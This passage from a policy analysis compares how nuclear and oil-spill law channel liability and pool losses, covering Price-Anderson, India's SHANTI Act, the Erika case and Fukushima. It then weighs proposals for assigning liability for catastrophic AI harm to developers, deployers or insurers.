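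Channelling may also prevent victims from claiming against the defendant best able to pay. After Fukushima, for example, residents could claim from the plant's operator but not from the companies that had built its reactors. In other pollution cases, courts and legislators often extend liability to companies that merely did business with a polluter that cannot pay, because this increases the money available (Boyd and Ingberman, 1996, *The "Polluter Pays Principle"*). American toxic waste law, for instance, can make a manufacturer pay to clean up a now-bankrupt dump where it sent its waste. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid badly run dumps, but it also creates long disputes over how much each company owes, which channelling prevents.

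Faure and Vanden Borre think the American version is better on both counts because victims can still sue several companies. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds. As long as the operator's cover pays, a supplier that loses in court loses no money, so its financial reason to take care is about as weak as it would be under the treaties. A trial could still give the supplier some reason to take care by exposing its mistakes and driving away customers, but economists who defend liability usually have in mind the threat of having to pay damages.

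### India's experiment with recourse

India tried to give victims a single defendant without freeing suppliers from liability. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 channelled victims' claims to the operator, in practice a state-owned company, and capped the operator's liability for a power reactor at 15 billion rupees. That was over $300 million at the time and is about $160 million at 2026 exchange rates. Unusually, section 17 let the operator recover from others what it had paid to victims.

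PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary* says the operator could seek recourse in three cases: if its contract provided for it, if the accident resulted from defective equipment or materials, or if someone had caused the damage deliberately. The Paris Convention allows recourse under a contract or for deliberate harm, but not for defects. A supplier could not easily use a contract to avoid recourse for defects. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025* explains that this right came from the statute, so it existed even if the contract did not mention it.

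The clause was largely a response to Bhopal, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, settled for $470 million, which many Indians considered a disgrace. In 2010, opposition parties, including the BJP (which has governed India since 2014), fought to stop the government from weakening the clause on suppliers because they did not want another foreign company to escape responsibility for a disaster in India.

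Foreign suppliers largely stayed away. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that they considered the legal risk commercially unviable. An insurance pool launched in 2015 to reassure them attracted little interest because companies worried about its cost and the liability that would remain. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes suppliers' exposure as open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India.

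The operator's claim against a supplier was limited, because it could not exceed what the operator had paid, and the Act capped that at 15 billion rupees. Losing that much would hurt a large reactor company but not destroy it. Suppliers worried more about open-ended liability under section 46 of the Act, which preserved claims under other laws. The Indian government insisted in 2015 that victims could not use section 46 to sue suppliers, but no court had confirmed this, so a supplier might have faced uncapped lawsuits from victims in addition to the operator's claim. Parliament could also have raised the cap during the decades that a reactor runs.

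The liability law probably deterred some suppliers, but nobody can say how many reactors India would have built without it. Russia's state-owned Rosatom agreed to build more reactors at Kudankulam in southern India after the Act passed, so some foreign suppliers could accept it, perhaps because a government backed them. Other projects faced problems besides the law. The American company Westinghouse, which had hoped to build six reactors in India, went bankrupt in 2017 because of projects in the United States. Price and local protests held up a French project at Jaitapur.

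The effect on safety is even less certain. Rathore (2026) argues in *Shared Liability* that the clause gave suppliers an important incentive to build safe equipment because they knew they might have to pay. This reasoning is sound for suppliers that kept selling, but it doesn't apply to those that refused to sell, and India has had no major reactor accident that would show whether the suppliers who stayed took more care.

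In December 2025, India's Parliament replaced the 2010 Act with the SHANTI Act, which removes the operator's right to recover from suppliers for defects. Under section 16, an operator can recover only if its contract expressly provides for it or if someone intended the damage, so India's rule now matches the treaties. An operator could in theory negotiate for the old protection, but the supplier would have to agree, and only a few companies in the world sell large reactors.

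The liability cap also changed, and now ranges from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees depending on the reactor's capacity, according to PRS Legislative Research. The cap for the largest plants is double the old limit. Their operators therefore have more at stake than before, while suppliers have almost nothing at stake.

Recourse would not have given victims any extra money, because it only shifted the cost of the capped sum from the operator to the supplier. Section 81 of the new Act does affect victims directly. As The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers* points out, it bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Act's own claims bodies have power to decide. Critics see this as closing the route that section 46 of the earlier Act had left open for suing the operator for more than that Act allowed.

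In August 2026 the government began consulting the public on detailed rules (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). The draft would partly replace liability with regulation. A foreign reactor design would need approval from its home country's regulator, and the technology would already have to be in operation somewhere (Rai, *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators*). These checks could keep an untested design out of India, but they would do less to stop a manufacturer from skipping a test on one batch of valves, the kind of carelessness that section 17 was meant to discourage.

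The draft also has rules to ensure the operator can pay. Private operators would need insurance or other financial security until they had removed all spent fuel from the storage pool. According to Asianet Newsable's *Govt's draft SHANTI Rules, 2026, propose strict nuke operator liability*, an operator that pledged shares or bonds would need a margin of 1 to 1.33, which presumably means 133 rupees of securities for every 100 rupees of cover. An expert group would review the liability limits every five years. The central government would assume liability for some of its own plants, which would not need insurance.

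### Channelling with a fund behind it

Channelling can work even when the liable party has little money, as oil shipping shows. A tanker often belongs to a company that owns nothing else and may be worthless after a wreck. Channelling every claim to that company would achieve almost nothing without another source of money.

Governments began writing the rules after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Two treaties, both revised in 1992, now work together. One, the Civil Liability Convention, makes the shipowner strictly liable for oil pollution up to a cap that depends on the size of the ship. The owner of any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The cap does not apply if the owner caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing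 that such damage would probably result.

This convention channels liability less strictly than the nuclear treaties. It bars victims from suing a list of parties, including the crew, pilots, salvors and any charterer, manager or operator of the ship, rather than everyone except the shipowner. A charterer is a company that hires a ship, often an oil company or trader in the case of a tanker. Anyone on the list loses this protection if they cause damage deliberately or recklessly, under the same test that removes the owner's cap. The owner keeps its right of recourse against others who contributed to the accident.

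The Fund Convention provides more money when the owner's liability cap is too low to cover the damage, or when the owner and its insurer cannot pay. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pay into an international fund, in proportion to the amount they receive. The oil industry therefore bears part of the loss without victims having to sue any oil company. But a company that hires a rusting tanker pays the same per tonne as one that hires the newest ship, so the fund does not reward companies for taking care.

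Tankers have nevertheless become much safer. Large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, which advises shipowners on spills. Little of this can be credited to the liability rules. Over the same period, governments required double hulls and inspected ships more often. Spills also fell in the United States, which never joined these treaties and has its own liability law.

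### How the *Erika* case reached Total

On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a 25-year-old tanker, broke in two in a storm off Brittany. It was carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil for the French oil company Total, and nearly 20,000 tonnes spilled. The oil polluted about 400 kilometres of coast, killed tens of thousands of seabirds and ruined the season for fishermen and hotels.

The shipowner's cap was about €13 million. The international fund brought the total available to about €185 million, but claims threatened to exceed that, so at first the fund paid only half of each approved claim. To leave more for others, Total and the French state agreed to wait until everyone else had been paid. From 2003, the fund could pay approved claims in full. The fund and the ship's insurer eventually paid about €130 million on nearly 6,000 claims.

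Many local authorities and environmental groups still thought this was too little. The fund covers clean-up costs, lost income and reasonable measures to restore the environment, but it does not pay for damage to nature itself. The convention also appeared to protect Total, because one of its subsidiaries had chartered the ship and charterers were on the list.

Victims got round this through a criminal trial. French law lets victims join a prosecution and claim damages in the same case. In January 2008 a Paris court convicted Total of causing pollution, along with the ship's owner, its manager and RINA, the Italian organisation that had certified the ship as fit to sail. Total ran its own inspection programme for the tankers it used, and the court found that Total had been careless in accepting the *Erika*. The court fined Total €375,000, a small sum for a company of its size, but also ordered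 the four defendants to pay about €192 million in damages between them. It held that channelling did not protect Total because the charterer was Total's subsidiary, not Total itself.

In 2010 an appeal court upheld Total's conviction for the pollution and raised the damages to about €200 million. Unlike the first court, however, it ruled that Total had acted as the real charterer, so the convention protected it from having to pay. By then, Total had paid about €170 million to most of the claimants under the first judgment.

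In September 2012, France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, accepted that Total could count as a charterer, but held that its failings in inspecting the ship were reckless and that it must have known damage would probably result. Total therefore lost its protection and was liable for the damages along with the other three.

The European Court of Justice had allowed another kind of claim in 2008, in a case brought by the village of Mesquer. It ruled that oil spilled at sea is waste under EU law. If the shipowner and the fund do not cover the full cost of dealing with it, national law must make the company that produced the oil pay the rest, provided its conduct contributed to the risk of the spill. Total therefore faced a claim as the producer of the oil, because the convention's list of protected parties does not include producers.

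These rulings got victims more money and gave oil companies a reason to be careful about the ships they hire. They also weakened the certainty that channelling is supposed to provide, since it took nearly 13 years to establish whether the convention protected Total. The Cour de cassation also created an odd incentive. The convention did not require Total to inspect the *Erika*, and the company was liable because it had chosen to inspect tankers and had done it badly. An oil company that never inspected a ship might find it easier to argue that it did not know the ship was dangerous.

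## How did nuclear power divide the loss between operators, industry and state?

Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear plant's own insurance would pay first after a serious accident. The owners of every large reactor in the country would then share the excess, up to a liability cap of about $16 billion. Victims would depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that. Japan did not cap its operators' liability, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster left one of them owing far more than it could pay.

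### The American layers

Each plant must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of each large reactor owes an equal share of the rest, up to $158.0 million per reactor. This payment is a retrospective premium, because nobody owes it until an accident has happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, counts 95 reactors in the pool, which gives

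$500 million + 95 × $158.0 million = $15.5 billion

If claims look likely to exceed this, owners also pay a 5% surcharge on their premiums, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives a newer, slightly lower total of about $16.1 billion, made up of $15.35 billion plus a surcharge of up to $742.7 million. The total is lower because it covers 94 reactors and leaves out San Onofre 1 in California. That reactor closed in 1992 but still belongs to the pool, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The premium per reactor is the same in both counts.

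With 95 reactors, accidents of different sizes would divide up like this:

| Damage to the public | Plant's own insurance | Owed for each reactor | Total from all owners | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $47 million | $4.5 billion | 0 |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $166 million | $15.8 billion | $33.7 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.5 billion | $166 million | $15.8 billion | $183.7 billion |

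The owners' money would arrive slowly because the law caps their payments at $24.7 million per reactor a year. To pay the full $158.0 million for one reactor, an owner would make six annual payments of that size and a seventh of about $10 million. The owners of all 95 reactors would together pay about $2.3 billion a year.

The limit protects owners from a bill they could not pay. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected reactor owners and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above $50 million, small companies and those with several reactors might struggle.

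Victims need not wait seven years if Congress agrees to advance the money. Under *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, the NRC must request an advance from public funds when a year's premiums fall short of that year's valid claims. Later premiums repay the Treasury with interest. The NRC must also guarantee the premiums of an owner that fails to pay, and it can secure repayment against the owner's plant and revenue. The government therefore carries some risk below the cap, but mostly as a lender.

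### How the government withdrew

In 1957 taxpayers would have paid almost 90% of the compensation available for a major nuclear accident. Insurers could offer only $60 million of cover, so Congress added an indemnity of $500 million and capped liability at the total, $560 million.

Congress decided in 1965 that the government indemnity would shrink by a dollar for every extra dollar of private cover. In 1975 it created the retrospective premium, initially $5 million per reactor, so each new reactor replaced $5 million of public money. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, $400 million in premiums and $160 million in private insurance covered the full $560 million. This reduced the indemnity for large reactors to zero, and the NRC has told Congress that it regards the indemnity as having "effectively been eliminated" since then.

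The cap had stayed at $560 million for 25 years while prices rose. In 2019 dollars, Arceneaux and colleagues put its value at about $5 billion in 1957 and $1.48 billion in 1982. Victims had therefore lost about 70% of their protection without Congress voting to reduce it. Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the maximum now rises with inflation every five years.

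The federal government still indemnifies the owners of smaller reactors. A reactor below 100 megawatts does not belong to the pool, and its owner needs at most $74 million of insurance. The government covers the rest of the liability up to the old figure of $560 million. It also indemnifies contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites for all their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident.

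### Is the state bound to pay above the cap?

For a large reactor, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". This promise gives victims no sum they could claim in court, and a later Congress could decide to provide less than that. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the arrangement as "not an indemnity nor a government guarantee".

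Some of the confusion comes from official publications. The Congressional Research Service's briefing says at one point that the NRC indemnifies reactor owners against awards above the limit, although it later explains that Congress must approve any such payment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says the US government guarantees the full amount of the operator's liability. This refers to the $15.35 billion and the surcharge, all of which is below the cap, but it is easy to misread as a promise to cover the full loss.

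Owners of large reactors do not need an indemnity above the cap, because nobody can recover more than that from them in court. Victims carry the risk that Congress will refuse to pay the rest.

The Act at least requires Congress to consider claims above the cap. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed it, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money and at least one plan for full compensation. The Act expressly allows Congress to impose a new charge on reactor owners after the accident instead of using general taxation. Owners therefore cannot be certain that the cap is the most they will pay.

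Meanwhile, a federal court would ration the available money. Once the court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments beyond 15% of the cap need its approval. The plan for distributing the rest must set money aside for illnesses that may appear years later, so that early claimants can't use up the fund first.

European governments promise victims less money, but the promise is more definite. In France, the operator's liability stops at €700 million. The state then pays until the total reaches €1.2 billion, and countries that have joined a supplementary treaty together contribute another €300 million. The resulting €1.5 billion is about a tenth of what the American system could raise.

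### The record since 1957

No American nuclear accident has yet been large enough to trigger a retrospective premium. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came closest. Insurers paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to claims and $29 million to expenses. This was well within the plant's insurance at the time, which NRC publications list as either $140 million or $160 million.

Insurers paid some of this quickly. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return any unused money. Some families returned a total of several thousand dollars. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. About 2,000 people claimed that radiation had made them ill, but the courts found too little evidence that they had received a dangerous dose. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

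Those claimants could not use the Act's waiver of defences, which Congress had added in 1966. It applies if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Claimants then need to prove only their injury, the size of their loss and a causal link to the radiation, not that anyone was at fault. They also have three years to sue from when they learn of their injury and its cause, however long ago the accident happened. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island had released too little radiation to qualify, and it has never made such a declaration.

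The waiver would therefore help most after a disaster, when fault might be hard to prove because the plant was destroyed. It would not help prove which cancers the radiation caused, since most cancers look the same whatever their cause.

The Supreme Court upheld the cap against a constitutional challenge in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), which OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210* lists as the leading case on the section. People living near two planned plants in North and South Carolina argued that the $560 million limit would deprive them of their property without due process if a disaster cost far more. A federal trial court had agreed, partly because it thought the limit encouraged carelessness.

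The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that Congress could reasonably cap liability to persuade private companies to build reactors. It also thought that an assured fund, the waiver of defences and Congress's commitment to act if the fund ran out gave victims a fair substitute for their ordinary right to sue. The Court answered the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness by saying that it did not weaken the NRC's licensing rules, and that an accident could still bankrupt a company by destroying its plant.

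The accident at Three Mile Island nine months later confirmed the last point. Cleaning up the site took around 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims and legal costs.

### What keeps operators careful

Operators have a strong reason to avoid accidents because their own plants would be damaged, but the liability rules add little to that incentive. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the pool share the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor would pay about 1% of the shared amount, even if it caused the accident. A company with 20 reactors would pay 21%, whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's.

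The fees that owners pay the government also don't reward safety. The Act sets the fee for an indemnity agreement at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, so a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts would owe $90,000 a year before any reduction. The fee doesn't depend on the owner's safety record or on how close the plant is to a big city.

Private insurers can make finer distinctions between plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that writes all this liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and bases its premiums partly on how the plants perform. But the financial incentive is small. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, so even a 20% discount would save only $220,000 a year. A large reactor generates hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year, and a single day's shutdown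 could easily cost its owner more than the discount.

Reactor owners also inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to assess each plant and compares its performance with others'. The mutual company that insures the plants against damage also uses these assessments. Retrospective premiums give owners a reason to support such a body, but a bigger reason is that a disaster anywhere could lead governments to close everyone's reactors. American plants have become more reliable since 1979, but nobody has managed to separate the insurers' contribution from that of the NRC's rules and the industry's own inspections.

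### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring the largest accidents. Economists have tried to estimate what that insurance would cost, with very different results:

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | For 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | about $22 million | $2.2 billion |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | about $2.3 million | $230 million |
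| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | about $0.6 million | $60 million |

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums insurers charged for the cover they did sell to infer how likely insurers thought accidents of various sizes were. They then extended these estimates to accidents above the cap. Their figure of $22 million applies to the law as Congress amended it in 1988. They found about $60 million for the earlier, much lower cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes kept the approach but corrected what they saw as a flaw in the calculation, which cut the estimated subsidy by about nine-tenths.

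The Congressional Budget Office also treated the subsidy as the value of insurance that owners did not have to buy, and estimated it at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Its figure is probably lower partly because the cap had risen from about $7 billion after the 1988 amendments to more than $10 billion, so less of any loss would exceed it.

An example with invented numbers shows why such estimates are so fragile. Suppose insurers' prices imply that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing more than $500 million. For a larger loss of L billion dollars, suppose the chance of exceeding it is

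(1/10,000) × (0.5/L)^a

where *a* determines how quickly the chance falls as the loss grows. Adding up the expected losses between the cap of $16.3 billion and a worst case of $200 billion gives the fair price of the missing insurance:

| Value of *a* | Effect on the chance of doubling the loss | Chance of exceeding the cap in a year | Expected loss above the cap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 1 in 57,000 | $1.4 million |
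| 1 | Halves | 1 in 326,000 | $125,000 |
| 2 | Falls by 75% | 1 in 10.6 million | $1,400 |

The highest result is a thousand times the lowest, even though all three assumptions give the same chance of an accident that exhausts the $500 million policy. Insurers never pay more than that, so their prices are little help in judging which assumption is right. All three published estimates also predate Fukushima, and later estimates might have assumed larger losses.

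The subsidy may be only $600,000 a year, but reactor companies insist they could not operate without it. Arceneaux and colleagues report that both power companies and suppliers would probably leave the industry if their liability had no limit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) notes that people consider the system crucial for building new reactors. The average subsidy can be small even when the worst case would destroy the company. Investors and lenders may refuse to accept that risk at any price, particularly if no insurer will cover it.

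The word "subsidy" can also mislead, because taxpayers would pay after a disaster only if Congress voted the money. Otherwise the people near the plant would provide the subsidy by going without compensation.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 45 feet high knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Under Japanese law the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), alone was liable for the damage, without limit. The law made an exception for extraordinary natural disasters, but the government refused to apply it.

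Japan made nuclear operators liable without limit but required them to have only ¥120 billion (then about $1.5 billion) of cover for a plant of this kind. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had sold TEPCO an indemnity against them, and it paid out the full ¥120 billion.

Estimates of the accident's total cost vary with what they include. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public exceeded $90 billion, while Arceneaux and colleagues put the damages from the accident at more than $200 billion. In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its own estimate to ¥23.4 trillion, about $160 billion at the time. Compensation to victims made up ¥9.2 trillion of this, so TEPCO's ¥120 billion of cover would have met just over 1% of their claims. Cleaning up contaminated land and storing the soil accounted for another ¥6.2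 trillion, and dismantling the plant for ¥8 trillion.

If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, its bondholders would have been paid before victims. In September 2011 the government instead created a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep the company solvent and fund its compensation payments. The government gives this body special bonds, which the body cashes as TEPCO needs money. TEPCO pays the victims, and the body repays the treasury over several decades. The limit on this funding started at ¥5 trillion and has since risen to ¥15.4 trillion, which covers every cost in the official estimate except dismantling the plant.

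Several groups share the repayment. TEPCO makes a special contribution out of its profits, and all of Japan's nuclear operators pay an annual levy. Since 2020, electricity customers across the country, including those of companies that never owned a reactor, have been paying ¥2.4 trillion of the bill through grid charges. The body also bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares for ¥1 trillion in 2012, and the government hopes to sell them at a profit to pay for cleaning up land. Taxpayers pay the interest on the advances and part of the cost of storing soil, and they will lose more if the shares sell for less than the government hopes.

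After the accident, the Japanese government in effect created an industry pool and made the other operators join it, though they had not agreed to this beforehand. They learned what they would owe only when the law changed, whereas American owners know in advance, at least up to the cap.

For victims, the rescue was much better than a bankruptcy. TEPCO began provisional payments within weeks, and a government committee set standard amounts so that most people did not have to sue. In 2022 the committee raised these amounts after courts had awarded some residents more. But Japan's Supreme Court ruled that year that the state was not liable to victims who had sued it for failing to regulate TEPCO properly.

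Under the American rules, three melted reactors might count as three accidents. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for three accidents. More than $42 billion of a $90 billion loss would still have depended on a vote in Congress.

Unlimited liability evidently did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami far higher than the plant's defences, at more than 15 metres, could reach the site, but managers commissioned another study instead of building a wall. The judgment-proof effect is one possible explanation, but a disaster on this scale was bound to ruin TEPCO's shareholders, who did lose more than 90% of their investment. The managers may not have believed the calculation, in which case no liability rule would have helped much.

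Shareholders later sued former executives, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, a sum no individual could afford. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Japan's experience shows a weakness in any pool that collects money after an accident, including one for the AI industry. All 54 Japanese reactors had shut within a year of the Fukushima disaster, and by 2026 only 15 were back in commercial service. The reactors' owners owed new levies just as their plants stopped earning. They could pay because they had other power stations and customers who had little choice but to accept higher bills. A disaster involving one AI model might also frighten customers away from other models, and unlike Japan's electricity customers, they could stop paying at once.

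AI also has far fewer companies to share a loss. If five developers had to raise the $15 billion that American reactor owners would contribute, each would owe $3 billion. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that more easily than many reactor owners could pay $158 million, so the differences in wealth between developers are a bigger problem than their small number. The government can also revoke a reactor owner's licence for not paying, whereas American developers need no licence to train a model.

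Instruments can detect radiation, which is an advantage for victims. The NRC can measure how much escaped and map where it went, even if nobody can prove who became ill because of it. Harm from an AI system leaves no comparable trace, so a law would have to define an AI accident without such a measurement.

Reactors change slowly enough for inspectors to get to know them. Every commercial reactor in the United States is cooled by ordinary water, and a plant runs for decades. AI developers, by contrast, release new models months apart, and a deployer can use a model in ways its developer never tested.

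Some new reactor designs fit poorly into nuclear power's existing liability categories. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in all. Because each reactor is below the 100-megawatt threshold, the whole plant would stay outside the pool and have a liability cap of $560 million, while a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would belong to the pool and have a cap of over $16 billion. Laws that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power can produce similar results, since a developer may be able to build a dangerous model just below the threshold.

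Neither the nuclear industry nor the AI industry has much experience of catastrophic losses. Between 1957 and 2018, American Nuclear Insurers received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in total, including expenses. These claims are little guide to a $50 billion accident, so nuclear engineers combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often a reactor core would suffer damage, then model where the radiation would go. In the plant studies that Arceneaux and colleagues collected, estimates of what the most extreme accident would cost outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The method is far from perfect, since Fukushima cost more than the top of that range. But AI has no equivalent, because nobody can break a model down into parts with known failure rates.

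American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but this does victims little harm because Price-Anderson provides separate cover. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general policies too, but no fund has replaced that cover.

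## To whom should liability for AI be channelled?

The drafters of the nuclear treaties had an obvious party to hold liable, since a nuclear plant has one operator that holds the licence, runs the reactor and decides who enters the site. AI has no equivalent party, because one company trains the model, another chooses what to connect it to, and sometimes a stranger downloads the weights and alters them.

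Lawmakers and scholars have suggested making only the developer liable, making developers liable while still allowing lawsuits against everyone else, or making the deployer liable. A legislature could also choose no one in advance and let courts divide the loss by fault, roughly as American courts do now.

### The developer alone

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the proposal closest to nuclear law. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for third-party harm from a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

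The developer would keep only a few defences, such as showing that the victim wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit her own losses. Trout's reasons for making the developer's liability exclusive are much the same as the nuclear industry's. In his later article on regulation by insurance, he adds that exclusive or no-fault liability works best if insurers are meant to police safety.

Because the definition includes near misses, the rule could apply to small losses. If an agent got into the controls of a power grid and did $1 million of damage before someone stopped it, the developer alone would owe that amount.

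Somebody would have to decide which events qualify, and Trout does not say who. In nuclear law, the NRC decides whether an accident was "extraordinary", which affects only the defences available. For AI, the decision would determine whom the victims can sue. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion, and a deployer's carelessness contributed to a loss that experts put at between $900 million and $1.1 billion. The deployer would argue for the higher figure, because it owes nothing above the threshold. The developer would argue for the lower one, and victims would have to wait while they argued.

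### Developers, with everyone else still open to lawsuits

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act), also makes developers strictly liable but gives nobody else immunity. Its strict liability begins when a model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
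- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A developer whose models caused two deaths a week would reach the threshold within a year, even without a large accident. Disruption of infrastructure has no minimum figure, so a shutdown at one important waterworks might be enough.

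The bill applies only to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to train a model. A machine doing a billion billion of these a second would take about three years to do that many. The threshold is in square brackets in the bill, so a state could choose another. The developer must also control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The bill does not cover a company that builds an equally dangerous model with less computation.

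One developer might train a model, a second might improve it with further training, and a third might release the weights. The bill makes all of them jointly and severally liable, provided each meets the definition of a frontier developer. Whoever pays can recover from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm.

This chain of developers also covers distillation, in which one company trains a model on the output of another company's model. The bill does not require the original company's consent. A developer could therefore be sued over a rival's imitation of its product, unless a court thought its part in the harm too remote.

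Deployers, cloud companies, resellers, end users and universities are exempt from the new strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, justifies this by saying that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model. But the exemption leaves claims under existing law in place. In the waterworks case, townspeople could sue the developer under the new Act and the dosing company for negligence, and so draw on the assets and insurance of both.

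The bill also cancels any contract that makes someone else indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. This protects a small deployer from standard terms that would otherwise require it to reimburse the developer. It would also prevent a large bank from agreeing with a developer to bear the risk of a system that the bank designed and runs.

Worse, a state that copied the clause word for word might cancel the developer's insurance for the harm that the Act covers, though Tsalidis presumably did not intend this. A liability insurance policy is an insurer's promise to indemnify its customer, and the bill makes no exception for insurers. A court could read an exception into the clause, but it would be better for the legislature to write one.

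Under a separate rule for open-weight models, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of anything derived from it, for five years after release. It is unclear whether liability ends after those five years, because another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm that their models cause, with no time limit. A court might decide that the five-year clause adds to that duty rather than ending it.

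### The deployer, or its insurer

European institutions once leaned towards placing liability on the deployer. Both the European Commission and the European Parliament suggested strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, according to *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe* (Buiten and Pullen, 2022).

A group of legal experts advising the Commission had recommended something similar in 2019. They thought strict liability should fall on whoever controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from it. They distinguished a "frontend operator", which decides how to use the system, from a "backend operator", which continues to define its features and support it. If a system had both, the one with more control over the risk would be liable.

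Under this test, the developer could easily still be the liable party. A company that runs a model on its own servers, changes it every few weeks and can cut off any customer looks very much like a backend operator with the greater control. But the dosing company might have more control over the particular risk if it decided on its own to let the system open valves without human approval. Victims might then need a trial to find out which company was liable, and the main purpose of channelling is to spare them that.

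In October 2020 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law along these lines. Operators of high-risk systems would have been jointly and severally liable and required to carry insurance. A developer that counted as both a backend operator and a producer would have stayed under product liability law. The Parliament also wanted to cap compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million for each operation of a system, shared among all the victims. If a discharge from one waterworks had hurt 10,000 people, they would have received at most €200 each on average. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

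Britain has gone further with self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. Injury claims have no upper limit, but property damage claims stop at £1.2 million per accident. A 2024 Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives, but victims still claim first from the insurer.

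The 2018 Act also lets the insurer seek reimbursement from an owner who alters the car's software in a way the policy forbids, or who fails to install an update that he should know is critical for safety. An injured pedestrian still gets paid, without having to wait for a court to decide whether the original software or the owner's changes caused the accident.

The British rule would be hard to copy for most AI. Drivers already had to insure their cars, and a car's number plate can be used to find its policy. AI agents have no such insurance requirement or number plate, and a victim may not know which company was running the agent. Car insurers can also rely on ordinary crashes being independent of each other and limited in size, although a bad software update could cause thousands on the same morning. The rule would work better for delivery robots or farm machinery than for a model used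 by hundreds of waterworks.

### Leaving it to the courts

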